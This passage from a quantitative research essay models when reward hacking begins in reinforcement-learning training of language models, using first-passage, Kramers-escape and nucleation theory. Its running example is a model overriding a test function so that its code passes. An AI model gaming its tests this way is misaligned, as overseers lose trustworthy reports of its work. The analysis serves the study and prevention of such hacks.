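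The hazard of an inverse Gaussian starts near zero, rises to a peak and then falls towards $v^2/2\sigma^2$, which is about 3.4% per step with $\sigma = 0.30$ (own calculation). A hack is therefore very unlikely in the early steps, whereas the geometric law gives every step the same hazard. Runs that have gone unusually long without a hack are close to memoryless.

#### A good fit doesn't identify the mechanism

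Onset times could fit an inverse Gaussian very well without coming from a random walk with drift. *First-passage time of a Brownian motion* (2023) constructs other random processes with exactly the same distribution of first-passage times, so we can't identify the underlying process from these times alone.

We can't even infer the direction of the drift from the crossing times. Suppose honest learning lowers the log-odds by an average of $|v|$ per step. A run can still cross the threshold by chance, with probability $e^{-2a|v|/\sigma^2}$. The runs that cross have the same distribution of crossing times as if the drift had been towards the hack, because reversing the sign of $v$ only multiplies the density by a constant.

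The share of runs that hack shows whether training is pushing runs towards the hack or they are crossing by luck. The probability of a lucky crossing is $e^{-2/\text{CV}^2}$, where CV is the coefficient of variation of the crossing times. This is 14% for a CV of 1, but only 4 in a million for a CV of 0.4 (own calculation). If most runs of a recipe hack, and at similar times, training is pushing them towards the hack, as in the running example, where every observed run without an intervention hacked within a narrow range of steps.

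### What happens without drift

The average push can also be zero. Rad and colleagues show that this happens when a grader passes wrong answers as often as right ones. Sampling noise still moves the policy, but in no consistent direction. The average push is also zero when a hack earns only as much reward as an honest answer. In the running example, this would apply to problems that the model already solves reliably.

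Setting $v = 0$ in the inverse Gaussian gives

$$f(t) = \frac{a}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,t^{-3/2}\,e^{-a^2/2\sigma^2t}.$$

The exponential factor approaches 1 for large $t$, so the density falls only as $t^{-3/2}$. The share of runs still waiting falls as $1/\sqrt{t}$, so halving it takes four times as many steps. Each run is certain to cross the threshold eventually, but the mean waiting time is infinite because the rare, extremely long waits contribute so much to it. *Trajectory-to-trajectory fluctuations in first-passage phenomena in bounded domains* (2013) notes that the exponent of −3/2 is universal for memoryless processes on a half-line, a result known as the Sparre Andersen theorem.

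With $a = 7.0$ and $\sigma = 0.30$, about 10% of driftless runs would cross within 200 steps and half within 1,200. After 120,000 steps, 5% would still not have crossed (own calculation). Real training runs are far too short to show such a tail. Instead, a large share of runs would be censored, meaning they ended before crossing, and the mean observed onset time would depend mainly on when people stopped training.

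A constant $\sigma$ probably overstates how far a rare hack's probability can wander. Random changes to the policy come largely from sampled hacks, so they become less frequent as the hack becomes rarer. A policy that moves away from the hack therefore loses much of the noise that could bring it back.

### Pooling unequal runs

Everything so far assumes that all runs share the same parameters. If they don't, a set of runs can show a long tail simply because some runs are slower than others.

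Suppose each run is memoryless with its own hazard $\lambda$, and that $\lambda$ varies between runs according to a gamma distribution, a flexible family for positive quantities, with shape $k$ and rate $\theta$. A run with hazard $\lambda$ is still waiting at time $t$ with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$. Averaging over all runs gives (own calculation)

$$S(t) = \left(\frac{\theta}{\theta+t}\right)^k, \qquad h(t) = \frac{k}{\theta+t}.$$

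The pooled hazard falls over time, even though each run's hazard is constant, because faster runs tend to reach onset early and leave the slower ones in the pool. With $k = 3$ and $\theta = 300$, the pooled hazard starts at 1% per step and drops to 0.5% by step 300 and 0.25% by step 900. By step 900, 1.6% of the runs have not reached onset, compared with about 0.01% if every run had a hazard of 1%. The CV is 1.73, and any mixture of exponential waits with different rates has a CV above 1.

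A run that has gone 900 steps without hacking is less likely than average to hack at the next step, because it was probably a slow run from the beginning. The pooled curve therefore doesn't show that long training makes a model safer.

Pooling also distorts waits that are not memoryless. If half the runs have onsets around step 60 and the other half around step 120, and each group has a CV of 0.1, the pooled CV is 0.35 (own calculation). A single histogram of all 33 recipes in the dataset by Deng and colleagues would have the same distortion.

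The same formula applies when the base rate is uncertain. Prime Intellect's base rate for "Tuesday" looks like one hit in 640 samples. If that is the true rate, then with 128 rollouts per step, the chance that the first "Tuesday" took more than 20 steps is under 2%. But if we treat every order of magnitude of the true rate as equally plausible before seeing the data, one hit in 640 gives a gamma distribution with $k = 1$ and a survival function of $1/(1+t/5)$ after $t$ steps. The chance of waiting more than 20 steps is then 20% (own calculation), so a long search for the first "Tuesday" is still unlikely.

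### Real drift and noise change during training

The inverse Gaussian needs a constant drift and constant noise, and a policy that is learning a rare hack has neither. As the hack becomes more common, it comes up more often, so the pushes come faster. Chakraborty (2026), in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, derives the mean waiting time for this more general case. If the drift $A(z)$ and the noise variance $B(z)$ depend on the log-odds $z$, then the mean remaining time $T(z)$ satisfies

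$$A(z)\,T'(z) + \tfrac{1}{2}B(z)\,T''(z) = -1,$$

with $T = 0$ at the threshold. When the noise is negligible, the second term disappears and the equation gives back the deterministic waiting times of the growth laws. Passage over a barrier is the case in which $A(z)$ points away from the threshold for part of the way.

Suppose every hack in the running example raises the log-odds of hacking by 0.05. The next hack is then about 5% more likely at each step, so it arrives about 5% sooner. The first wait averages 4.3 steps, the second 4.1, and so on, and the total averages 90 steps. With this feedback, the CV of the total is 0.16, lower than the 0.22 for 21 equal pushes (own calculations).

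The waits for the first 20 hacks account for 86% of the variance in the onset time. These hacks take about 57 steps on average, and the hacking rate is still only 0.24% by then. If this is roughly right, chance has largely determined when onset will happen before an ordinary plot shows any sign of it. But the calculation only includes randomness in when hacks occur. The pushes also vary in size, and updates from other rollouts also move the log-odds, so onset times should vary more in real runs.

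#### The learning rate changes during the run

Deng and colleagues raise the learning rate over ten steps and then lower it along a cosine curve. *First passage time statistics of Brownian motion with purely time dependent drift* (2010) treats walks whose drift and noise change over time, and gives simple solutions when the drift stays proportional to the noise variance. A learning-rate schedule breaks this condition, because halving the learning rate halves the drift but quarters the variance.

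A falling learning rate can also end the process before it reaches the threshold. Take a cosine schedule over 200 steps, ignore the warm-up, and measure progress in steps at the peak learning rate. A run that reaches onset at step 90 has made 76 of the 100 available units of progress. If the peak rate is $3\times10^{-5}$ instead of $7\times10^{-5}$, only 43 of these units are available, and the average run never reaches the threshold (own calculation). Deng and colleagues trained with this lower rate, and both their simulator and samples of five real runs matched the median onset of the held-out runs with an error of exactly zero. This is most likely because most of these runs never reached one half, so their onset was recorded as the final step.

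#### Momentum correlates the steps

In a random walk with independent steps, the next step doesn't depend on earlier ones. The optimizer in these runs, AdamW, instead moves the weights along a running average of recent gradients, keeping 90% of the previous average at each step. The push from a single hack is therefore spread over many steps, with an average delay of nine steps. To predict where the policy will go next, we need both this running average and the current log-odds, so the simulator by Deng and colleagues tracks both.

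Over long periods, momentum hardly changes the total effect of the noise. But its averaging makes each step smoother, so an estimate of $\sigma$ based on step-to-step changes would be too low. With a momentum of 0.9, it would be too low by a factor of about 4.4, and so would the predicted CV (own calculation, which ignores AdamW's other rescaling).

#### A crossing can reverse

A run can cross the threshold and later fall back below it. *On the excursions of drifted Brownian motion and the successive passage times* (Abundo, 2016) derives the distribution of the second and later times at which a random walk crosses a line. In the drift-and-noise model, a walk that has just reached the threshold later falls back by a distance $b$ with probability $e^{-2vb/\sigma^2}$. With $v = 0.078$ and $\sigma = 0.30$, about 15% of runs that reach one half would later fall back to a quarter (own calculation).

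Real hacks are probably more stable than the constant-drift model predicts. Under the growth laws, the hacking rate rises fastest around one half, whereas the model assumes the same drift at every rate. In Prime Intellect's "silver" runs, the word's rate stayed above one half once it had crossed. Reversals are a bigger concern at low thresholds, where the drift is still weak and a few unusual batches can move the rate above the threshold and back below it.

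## Is the onset an escape over a barrier?

If a barrier separates the policy from the hack, training on average pushes the policy back towards honest behaviour for part of the way, and only an unusual run of noise can carry it across. In 1940, Kramers calculated the mean time a particle in a liquid takes to make such a crossing.

### Kramers' formula

The particle sits in a well, a dip in an energy curve $U(x)$. Molecules of the liquid jostle it at random, and between jolts it slides back towards the bottom. On one side, the energy rises to a barrier and then falls into a second well. If friction is so strong that the particle keeps no momentum (the overdamped case), it moves according to

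$$dx = -\frac{U'(x)}{\gamma}\,dt + \sqrt{\frac{2\Theta}{\gamma}}\,dW,$$

where $\gamma$ is the friction, $\Theta$ is the temperature in units of energy, and $dW$ is a normally distributed random kick with variance $dt$.

The mean time to escape follows from the equation for the mean remaining time in the previous section, with $A = -U'/\gamma$ and $B = 2\Theta/\gamma$. Chakraborty solves it for a particle that can't leave past a point $x_l$ on the left and has escaped once it reaches a point $x_c$ beyond the barrier:

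$$T(x) = \frac{\gamma}{\Theta}\int_x^{x_c} e^{U(y)/\Theta}\int_{x_l}^{y} e^{-U(w)/\Theta}\,dw\,dy.$$

This result is exact. When the barrier is much higher than the temperature, each integral gets nearly all of its value from one place. The inner integrand has a sharp peak at the bottom of the well, $x_a$, and the outer one at the top of the barrier, $x_b$. Near those points both integrands look like bell curves, whose areas depend only on the curvature of $U$. Multiplying the two areas and taking the inverse gives the escape rate:

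$$k = \frac{\sqrt{U''(x_a)\,|U''(x_b)|}}{2\pi\gamma}\;e^{-\Delta U/\Theta}, \qquad \Delta U = U(x_b) - U(x_a).$$

Roughly, the fraction in front sets the rate of escape attempts, and the exponential is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Reaching the top takes half as long on average as escaping, because a particle at the top is equally likely to fall either way.

The waiting time is exponential because the particle forgets its past attempts. After about $\tau = \gamma/U''(x_a)$, its relaxation time, its position no longer depends on where it started. Each interval of this length is therefore close to an independent attempt with the same small success probability $q$. The chance of no success by time $t$ is

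$$S(t) = (1-q)^{t/\tau} \approx e^{-kt}, \qquad k = q/\tau.$$

The hazard is constant and the CV is 1, as it is for the discovery of a very rare hack.

The formula requires a barrier well above the temperature. Otherwise the particle can cross before it has settled, and the crossing time depends on where it started. The landscape and the temperature must also stay fixed or change slowly compared with the relaxation time, and the noise must be equally strong everywhere. The formula can still be fairly accurate when the barrier is only a few times the temperature. In *Non-Equilibrium Stochastic Dynamics as a Unified Framework for Insight and Repetitive Learning*, Kim (2026) simulated a particle in two wells separated by a barrier of height 1. At temperatures from 0.22 to 0.50, the observed rates were between 0.81 and 1.30 times the predicted ones. At a temperature of 0.22, the formula gives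 a mean wait of about 105 time units, compared with a relaxation time of an eighth of a unit (own calculation).

### Training noise as a temperature

Stochastic gradient descent, the basic training algorithm for neural networks, estimates the slope of the loss from a small random batch of examples. The estimate is noisy, and this noise can play the part of the jostling molecules. Suppose the learning rate is $\alpha$, a batch holds $n$ examples, and the gradient of a single example has variance $C$. Each step then moves a weight by $-\alpha$ times the true slope, plus noise with variance $\alpha^2C/n$. If one step counts as a time of $\alpha$, there are $1/\alpha$ steps per unit of time, and the noise adds up to a variance of $\alpha C/n$. With the friction set to 1, Kramers' particle has a variance of $2\Theta$ per unit of time, so

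$$\Theta = \frac{\alpha C}{2n}.$$

This is the effective temperature. A higher learning rate raises it and a larger batch lowers it.

Because the temperature is in the exponent, moderate changes to a training recipe can greatly change the waiting time. If the barrier is 5 times the temperature, the exponential factor in the waiting time is $e^5 \approx 148$. Doubling the batch halves the temperature, so the factor becomes $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$. The escape then takes about 148 times as many steps and, because each step uses twice as many examples, about 300 times as many examples. A larger batch speeds up discovery, however, because doubling the rollouts per step roughly halves the wait for a rare hack.

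The rule is different for AdamW, the optimizer in the running example. AdamW divides each gradient by its recent typical size. If noise makes up most of the gradient, that size falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ and the division cancels part of the benefit of a larger batch. The temperature is then proportional to $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$, and doubling the batch raises the factor from 148 to about 1,200 instead of 22,000 (own calculation).

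Real gradient noise also differs from thermal noise in that its strength varies with direction and with the current weights, as Farid (2026) points out in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, a review of about 200 papers. The weights therefore don't settle into the distribution a thermal particle would have at the same temperature, and they can circulate instead of coming to rest.

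### The dispute over the escape rate

Around 2021, several groups tried to derive an escape rate for this kind of noise. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama adapted Kramers' approach to noise that is stronger in directions where the loss curves more. In the version that Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2021), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, restate, the rate is

$$k = \frac{|k_b|}{2\pi}\exp\left[-\frac{2n\,\Delta L}{\alpha}\left(\frac{s}{k_a} + \frac{1-s}{|k_b|}\right)\right].$$

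Here $\Delta L$ is the height of the barrier in the loss, $k_a$ and $k_b$ are the curvatures at the minimum and at the top of the barrier, and $s$ is the fraction of the path on which the curvature resembles that of the minimum. Training leaves a sharp minimum exponentially faster than a flat one with the same barrier, because the noise is stronger at the sharp minimum.

Liu and colleagues objected that this treats training as continuous motion, although training takes finite steps. Larger steps scatter the weights more widely around the minimum, so they escape more often. The correction multiplies the term $s/k_a$ by $1 - \alpha k_a/2$. If that term contributes 10 to the exponent and $\alpha k_a$ is 0.5, the contribution falls to 7.5 and escape becomes about 12 times as fast (my calculation, ignoring the prefactor). They tested this by multiplying the whole loss by a constant. The continuous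 formula predicts no change in the ratio of the escape rate to $|k_b|$, but the observed ratio rose, as the corrected formula predicts. However, the corrected curve matched the data only after they rescaled it by a fitted constant.

Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, disagreed about what the barrier is. For a squared-error loss, they showed that the noise is roughly proportional to the loss itself. A minimum with a low loss is then also a quiet place, and the rate depends on the ratio of the losses instead of their difference:

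$$k \propto \left[\frac{L_b}{L_a}\right]^{-\left(\frac{n}{\alpha h} + 1 - \frac{d}{2}\right)},$$

where $L_a$ and $L_b$ are the losses at the minimum and at the top, $h$ is the curvature at the minimum along the escape path, and $d$ is the number of directions with substantial curvature. Take one barrier from a loss of 0.01 to 0.02 and another from 0.001 to 0.011. Both have a height of 0.01, but the ratios are 2 and 11. With an exponent of 10, the factor in the waiting time is about 1,000 in the first case and 26 billion in the second (own calculation). If the loss at the minimum is exactly zero, there is no noise and the weights never leave.

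Mori and colleagues tested their formula on linear regression and on a network with ten hidden units, averaging 100 runs per setting. The waiting times followed the predicted power law. Because they couldn't tell when a network had crossed a real barrier, they used a loss threshold in its place and timed how long the loss took to exceed it. For the network, they estimated from the curvatures that $d$ was about 10, then chose $d = 9$ to match the data.

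Another problem is that all these rates assume the weights have already settled in the well. Ibayashi and Imaizumi (2021) note in *Exponential Escape Efficiency of SGD from Sharp Minima in Non-Stationary Regime* that settling can take a number of steps proportional to the number of parameters. Without this assumption, they derive an exit time that still grows exponentially with $n/\alpha$, although only in the limit of small learning rates.

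The 2021 papers agree fairly well on how strongly the wait depends on learning rate and batch size, but they disagree on what counts as the height of the barrier. Farid adds a third possibility, that gradient noise occasionally makes a jump large enough to carry the weights past the barrier on its own. According to Farid, no one has yet measured which of these laws holds in language model pretraining.

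### Grokking as an escape

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, June 2026) applied the simple Kramers form to grokking, another sudden change in training. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then abruptly does well on those too. If grokking were an escape over a barrier, it would be a precedent for explaining the onset of reward hacks in the same way.

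Ersoy and Wiesner used a deliberately simple network with three layers, no nonlinearities and 170 parameters. The task has two features to learn, one slightly weaker than the other, and training penalizes large weights. When the penalty is high enough, learning the weaker feature would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the error, so the network drops it. They trained networks into this state, lowered the penalty until learning the weaker feature should reduce the total loss again, and timed how long the networks took to learn it. They ran each experiment with 50 random seeds.

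| Starting point | Typical wait in epochs |
|---|---|
| Random weights | about 10 |
| One feature learned | about 5,500 |
| No feature learned | over 10,000, in two stages |

An epoch is one pass over the training data, here eight steps. In a separate experiment with only 25 training examples, test error stayed high for about 1,500 epochs and then fell sharply, as is usual in grokking.

To test for an escape, they varied the learning rate over a factor of ten and plotted the logarithm of the mean wait against the inverse of the effective temperature. Kramers' formula predicts a straight line whose slope is the height of the barrier. A line explained 99.1% of the variation, but its slope gave a barrier of 0.15 ± 0.05, whereas the barrier on the lowest route out of the well should have been about 0.003.

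Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the fiftyfold gap to the other directions in the 170-dimensional space. A particle can miss a narrow pass even when the pass is low, which lengthens the wait. But the correction in their appendix is proportional to the temperature, so dividing by the temperature turns it into a constant. This constant moves the whole line up or down and leaves the slope at 0.003. A more likely cause is the conversion from learning rate to temperature, which uses the total noise over all parameters. If the noise along the escape route is much weaker than this estimate, the fitted barrier is too high by the same factor.

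The theoretical barrier of 0.003 is also doubtful. Solving the paper's equation for the top of the barrier with the stated settings gives a barrier of about 0.028. By the same equations, the loss is about 0.02 higher in the state with both features than in the state with one (own calculations). That would make the trapped state the better one, so the paper probably contains an error in the equations or the settings.

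The straight line explains 99.1% of the variation, but this is weaker evidence for a barrier than it seems. On a plateau without a barrier, halving the learning rate doubles the wait. With the same five learning rates, this relationship would give a straight line that explains 91% of the variation (own calculation). Ersoy and Wiesner also kept the batch size fixed at 64, so they didn't test the ratio of learning rate to batch size. They report only mean waits, although 50 seeds would have been enough to check whether the waits were exponentially distributed.

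Grokking has rival explanations too. Farid cites work by Nanda and colleagues in which measures of the network's internal circuits improved steadily before the test accuracy jumped. A particle waiting in a well makes no such steady progress. Ersoy and Wiesner's experiment shows that a network can stay trapped for thousands of epochs in a state that a random start avoids within ten, but it is only moderate evidence that the trapped networks escaped as Kramers' formula describes.

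### When does a reward hack have a barrier?

A single-move hack that earns a reward whenever the model samples it has no barrier. It sits on the plateau of the two-action model. The override of `run_tests()` in the running example is close to this case, because it takes only one short function definition.

The sampler also doesn't have to climb a barrier to produce a rare answer. Farid makes this point about language models stuck in repetition loops, which they leave by choosing a single unlikely token. The probability of choosing that token has the same exponential form as Kramers' rate, with the sampling temperature in place of $\Theta$ and the gap between the model's scores for the two tokens in place of the barrier. In the two-action model, a base rate of 0.09% corresponds to a gap of 7.0 at a sampling temperature of 1. At a sampling temperature of 0.5, the mean wait for the first hack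 would grow from 5 steps to about 4,800 (own calculation). The text does escape in this case, but the weights stay where they were until an update reinforces the hack.

#### Hacks with several parts

A barrier can arise when a hack has several parts and an incomplete hack scores worse than honest work. Suppose a hack needs two changes to the code, and either change alone breaks the solution. The complete hack earns 1, a partial one earns 0, and honest work earns $h$ on average. If the policy makes each change independently with probability $x$, the expected reward is

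$$J(x) = h(1-x)^2 + x^2.$$

The reward first falls as $x$ rises, reaches its lowest point at $x = h/(1+h)$, and only then climbs towards 1. The drop from $x = 0$ to that point is $h^2/(1+h)$ (own calculations):

| Average honest reward | Each part must reach | Height of the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17% | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 44% | 0.36 |

If each part has a base rate of 3%, the complete hack has a base rate of 0.09%, as in the running example. With an average honest reward of 0.2, the complete hack would have to become about 30 times as common before training favoured it, and until then the average push would be against it. The barrier is higher for a model that is better at the honest task, so it grows as the model learns that task, which violates the requirement of a fixed landscape.

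This barrier depends on the two changes being independent. Expected reward is an average over complete rollouts, so shifting probability directly from honest answers to complete hacks always raises it. A policy that can learn "both changes or neither" therefore has no barrier. Language models write one token after another and can make the second change depend on the first, so they fall between the independent case and the "both or neither" case. Suppose the first change occurs with probability $a$ and the second follows it with probability $b$. The expected reward is then $(1-a)h + ab$, so making the first change more often raises expected reward only if $b > h$, meaning that starting the hack leads to a complete hack more often than honest work succeeds.

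If $b$ is below $h$, training makes the first change rarer, so the model samples the second less and less often. Raising $b$ first and $a$ afterwards would still reach the hack without ever losing reward. But the first change may become too rare before $b$ has grown enough, and the policy can then look trapped even though no barrier separates it from the hack.

The scoring in the running example has a mild version of this. A failed override that compiles scores 0.5, the same as a failed honest attempt. At first, about a fifth of honest attempts succeed, so overrides score higher on average only if more than a fifth of them work. If fewer work, the average update discourages overrides as a group while still reinforcing the ones that succeed.

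#### Penalties for leaving the starting policy

Many training recipes subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy moves away from its starting point. This penalty alone may not create a barrier around the starting policy. Kim discusses a similar case, elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Kim argues that such a penalty only holds the weights in place, and that a barrier appears when the penalty competes with the pull of a new task.

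Whether that competition produces a barrier depends on how the penalty measures distance. The usual choice in reinforcement learning for language models is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities of the two policies. In the two-action model, with a penalty of strength $\kappa$ and starting log-odds $z_0$, the slope of the penalized reward with respect to the hacking rate is

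$$\frac{dJ}{dp} = 1 - \kappa(z - z_0).$$

The slope is positive at the start and only decreases, so there is no barrier. The penalty instead stops the hack from spreading further once $z$ has risen by $1/\kappa$. A hack with a base rate of 0.09% can reach 50% only if $\kappa$ is below about 0.14 (own calculation).

A penalty on squared distance in the weights, by contrast, can put a better state behind a barrier, as in Kramers' problem. If we treat $z$ as the weight and subtract $\frac{\kappa}{2}(z-z_0)^2$ from the reward, the penalty soon outgrows the tiny initial gain from hacking. With $\kappa = 0.02$, the policy settles at a hacking rate of 0.094%, where the penalized reward is about 0.001. As the hacking rate increases further, the penalized reward falls to −0.13 at 11% and then rises to 0.095 at 79% (own calculation).

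#### A rare hack brings little noise

Even if there is a barrier, the noise may be too weak to carry the policy over it. The noise from sampled hacks fades as the hack becomes rarer. In the two-action model, its variance at a hacking rate of 0.09% is about an eleventh of its variance at 1% (own calculation). The formula by Mori and colleagues describes a similar effect, in which the places with the least noise are the hardest to leave. A penalty on the weights doesn't weaken in the same way, so the policy is most firmly stuck when the hack is rarest. In a real network, updates for other behaviour also shift the hacking rate through shared weights. That noise remains when the hack is rare, but it may not point along the route to the hack.

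The noise also isn't normally distributed. Averaging over a large batch makes noise approximately normal only if many rollouts contribute to it. In the running example, about 79% of steps contain no hack, and a single rewarded hack can produce a large update. The noise is better modeled as rare large jumps than as constant small fluctuations.

#### The timing in the running example

Kramers' conditions fit the running example badly. The model has four billion parameters, so by the estimate of Ibayashi and Imaizumi it could not settle in a well within 200 steps. The temperature isn't constant either, because the learning rate falls along a cosine curve. If the barrier were 5 times the temperature at the peak learning rate, halving the learning rate would make escape take about 300 times as many steps. The exponential would contribute a factor of 148, and the halved step size a factor of 2.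 About 87% of the total hazard would fall in the first 50 of the 200 steps (own calculation, which ignores the warm-up and assumes that the formula holds at each moment).

The observed onsets came around steps 80 to 100. If the wait were exponential with a mean of 90 steps, only 8% of runs would fall in that window (own calculation). A quick escape followed by a long, regular growth phase could still produce such onsets, but the barrier would then explain little of the wait. Deng and colleagues also found that more rollouts per problem can make onset earlier, whereas under barrier escape a lower effective temperature should delay it. For a hack this simple, there is fairly strong evidence that crossing a barrier does not account for most of the wait. Hacks that need several coordinated steps are better candidates for barrier escape, if the model can't easily learn the steps together.

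## Does a hack need a critical seed, as a crystal does?

Nucleation is escape over a barrier in a system with many places where the escape can start. The usual example is supercooled water. Ice is more stable than liquid water below 0 °C, but small drops of pure water can stay liquid down to about −38 °C. This is because forming a tiny ice crystal takes more energy than it releases, so the crystal melts again unless chance makes it large enough to keep growing. A reward hack would behave like this if it tended to die out when it occurred on only a few prompts, but tended to spread to the rest once it occurred on enough of them.

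### Surface against bulk

Chakraborty derives the barrier for a spherical droplet of radius $R$. Turning a unit of volume into the new state releases an energy $g$. Each unit of surface costs an energy $\epsilon$, because molecules there have fewer neighbours of their own kind. The total is

$$\Delta G(R) = 4\pi R^2\epsilon - \frac{4\pi}{3}R^3 g.$$

The surface grows as $R^2$ and the volume as $R^3$, so the cost wins for small droplets and the gain wins for large ones. Setting the slope to zero gives the critical radius and the height of the barrier:

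$$R^* = \frac{2\epsilon}{g}, \qquad \Delta G^* = \frac{16\pi\epsilon^3}{3g^2}.$$

Droplets tend to shrink if they are smaller than $R^*$ and grow if they are larger. Critical seeds appear at a rate per unit volume of $I \propto e^{-\Delta G^*/\Theta}$, with the same exponential as in Kramers' formula.

This rate is extremely sensitive to conditions. If the barrier is 10 times the temperature, halving the gain $g$ raises it to 40 times the temperature, and seeds become about $10^{13}$ times rarer (own calculation). Dust lowers the barrier because a crystal that forms on a grain needs less surface energy, which is why ordinary water freezes only a few degrees below zero. If the surface required no energy, there would be no barrier and no critical size.

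Physicists often test the theory on the Ising model, a simulated magnet made of spins that point up or down. On a square lattice, neighbouring spins have lower energy when they point the same way, with coupling strength $J$. The spins all start up, and an external field of strength $h$ then reverses to favour down. Flipping a square patch of side $\ell$ to down adds $8J\ell$ of energy at its edges and removes $2h\ell^2$ through the field. The total energy change peaks at a critical side of $2J/h$, which gives a barrier of $8J^2/h$. With $h = 0.2J$, the patch has to reach 10 by 10 spins, crossing a barrier of $40J$, before further growth lowers the energy (own calculation).

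### When one seed decides

In a small system, the first critical seed converts everything before a second one appears. This requires a seed to grow through the whole system in less time than the average wait for a seed, according to van Beijeren's *The uphill turtle race; on short time nucleation probabilities*. Critical seeds form in a volume $V$ at a rate $k = IV$, where $I$ is the rate per unit volume, so the wait is exponential with mean $1/k$, and doubling the volume halves the mean wait.

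The rate isn't constant from the beginning, though. Van Beijeren compares seeds to turtles that start at the bottom of a hill and wander at random, with a tendency to slide back down. At first no turtle is anywhere near the top. Arrivals become steady only after some turtles have spread along the slope. In the same way, a system needs time to build up its normal population of middle-sized seeds. After this build-up, the share of systems still waiting is

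$$S(t) \approx e^{-k(t-t_d)}.$$

This is a shifted exponential, with a delay $t_d$ followed by a memoryless wait. Its mean is $t_d + 1/k$ and its standard deviation is $1/k$, so its CV is $1/(1+kt_d)$.

Brendel, Barkema and van Beijeren, in *Nucleation times in the 2D Ising model*, tested both parts of this formula without fitting any constants. In separate simulations, they measured the energy of clusters of each size and how fast cluster edges move. From these measurements they calculated a delay of 234 time units, where one unit gives each spin one chance to flip on average. Direct simulations on lattices of 32 by 32, 64 by 64 and 128 by 128 spins gave delays between 228 and 239. Across different fields and temperatures, the memoryless part of the wait varied by a factor of more than 10,000, and the predictions were mostly within 20% of the measurements.

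The delay hardly depends on the size of the lattice because each seed goes through it separately. The rest of the wait is shorter on larger lattices. It averaged 1,990 units on the middle lattice, which implies about 8,000 on the smallest and 500 on the largest. The CV of the total wait would then be roughly 0.97 on the smallest lattice, 0.89 on the middle one and 0.68 on the largest (own calculation).

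Overall measurements can also hide the delay. Wang, Barros and colleagues (2007), in *Approaching equilibrium and the distribution of clusters*, reversed the field in 5,000 simulated magnets. The average magnetization settled within about 1.5 time units, but the nucleation rate kept rising until about 60. Small clusters reached their normal numbers quickly, but large ones took longer, and a critical seed had about 25 spins. If hacks nucleate, the hazard may therefore still be rising after the reward curve has flattened.

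For the running example, a shifted exponential with a delay of 80 steps and a memoryless wait averaging 10 steps puts 86% of onsets between steps 80 and 100 (own calculation). When a single seed nucleates, however, the delay is normally much shorter than the wait that follows. The delay can be the longer of the two if onset is the first success among very many seeds. Van Beijeren shows that the time of the first success then becomes sharply defined, although its relative spread shrinks only as $1/\log N$ for $N$ seeds.

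### When many seeds grow at once

A large lake takes a long time to freeze even if the first crystals form immediately, because they still have to grow across it. Kolmogorov, Johnson and Mehl, and Avrami worked out this case around 1940. Suppose seeds appear at a constant rate $I$ per unit volume and their edges advance at speed $v$ in $d$ dimensions. A seed that appeared at time $s$ fills a volume of $c_d v^d(t-s)^d$ by time $t$, where $c_3 = 4\pi/3$. A given point is still unconverted if no seed appeared near enough and early enough to reach it. The expected number of seeds that could have reached it is

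$$\int_0^t I\,c_d\,v^d(t-s)^d\,ds = \frac{c_d\,I\,v^d\,t^{d+1}}{d+1}.$$

Seeds appear independently, so the probability that none of them reached the point is

$$X(t) = \exp\left[-\frac{c_d\,I\,v^d}{d+1}\,t^{d+1}\right].$$

This is Avrami's law, and $X(t)$ is also the share of the system still in the old state. The time to convert half the system scales as $I^{-1/(d+1)}$. In three dimensions, making seeds 16 times rarer doubles that time but makes the wait for a single decisive seed 16 times as long.

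Chance also matters much less, because early starts in some places partly offset late starts in others. In two dimensions, if about 20 seeds have appeared by the halfway point, the CV of the halfway time is about 0.1 (own calculation, which ignores overlaps between growing regions). So even though each seed forms through a rare chance event, many-seed nucleation can produce onsets as regular as those in the running example.

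Avrami's law can be tested by plotting $\ln(-\ln X)$ against $\ln t$, which should give a straight line with slope $d+1$. Even some magnets fail this test. *Multiple crossover in the decay of metastable volume fraction* (2025) reports that the slope changes at several points during the reversal of a needle-shaped magnet. The law also fails in very strong fields. *Metastable lifetimes in a kinetic Ising model* explains that the magnet then no longer reverses through separate droplets. The old state is unstable everywhere, so the whole system starts to change without a seed. The two-action model of hacking resembles this case, because any hacking rate above zero grows on average.

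### Prompts as sites

The natural translation treats each training prompt as a site where hacking can start.

| Nucleation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Site | Training prompt |
| New state | The policy mostly hacks on that prompt |
| Growth | Hacking on one prompt makes it more likely on others |
| Gain from the bulk | Extra reward from the hack |
| Surface cost | Anything that discourages a hack limited to a few prompts |
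| Dust | Prompts on which the hack is unusually easy |

Growth and dust have plausible counterparts in reward hacking. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to choose training orders and find high-risk prompts, and changes based on its predictions delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% in real runs. *Nucleation in scale-free networks* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2010) found that impurities at the best-connected points of a network raise the nucleation rate far more than impurities at random points. But high-risk prompts would matter under any model in which hacks are easier to find on some prompts than on others, so Deng and colleagues' result doesn't favour nucleation in particular.

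A critical size has a workable definition. In simulated magnets, Wang and colleagues copied the system at a chosen moment, restarted each copy with different random numbers, and counted how often the largest cluster kept growing. A seed is critical when it keeps growing in half of the copies. The same procedure works on a training checkpoint, where it matches the earlier definition of establishment but with a threshold of 50% instead of 95%. A critical seed in the sense of nucleation theory would also need a fairly consistent size. For example, we could speak of a critical size of ten if half of the copies went on to hack when the policy hacked on about ten related prompts, and this number was similar from run to run.

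### A toy rule with a critical size

Suppose $M$ related prompts share a common tendency to hack. The policy currently hacks on $m$ of them. During one pass over the prompts, each of these $m$ pushes the common tendency up by $u$, while honest solutions on each of the others push it down by $w$. The total change is

$$mu - (M-m)w.$$

The net push toward hacking is positive only if $m$ exceeds $m^* = Mw/(u+w)$. Below this threshold, the honest prompts have the stronger effect and the policy drifts back, while above it, each newly converted prompt adds to the push and hacking spreads.

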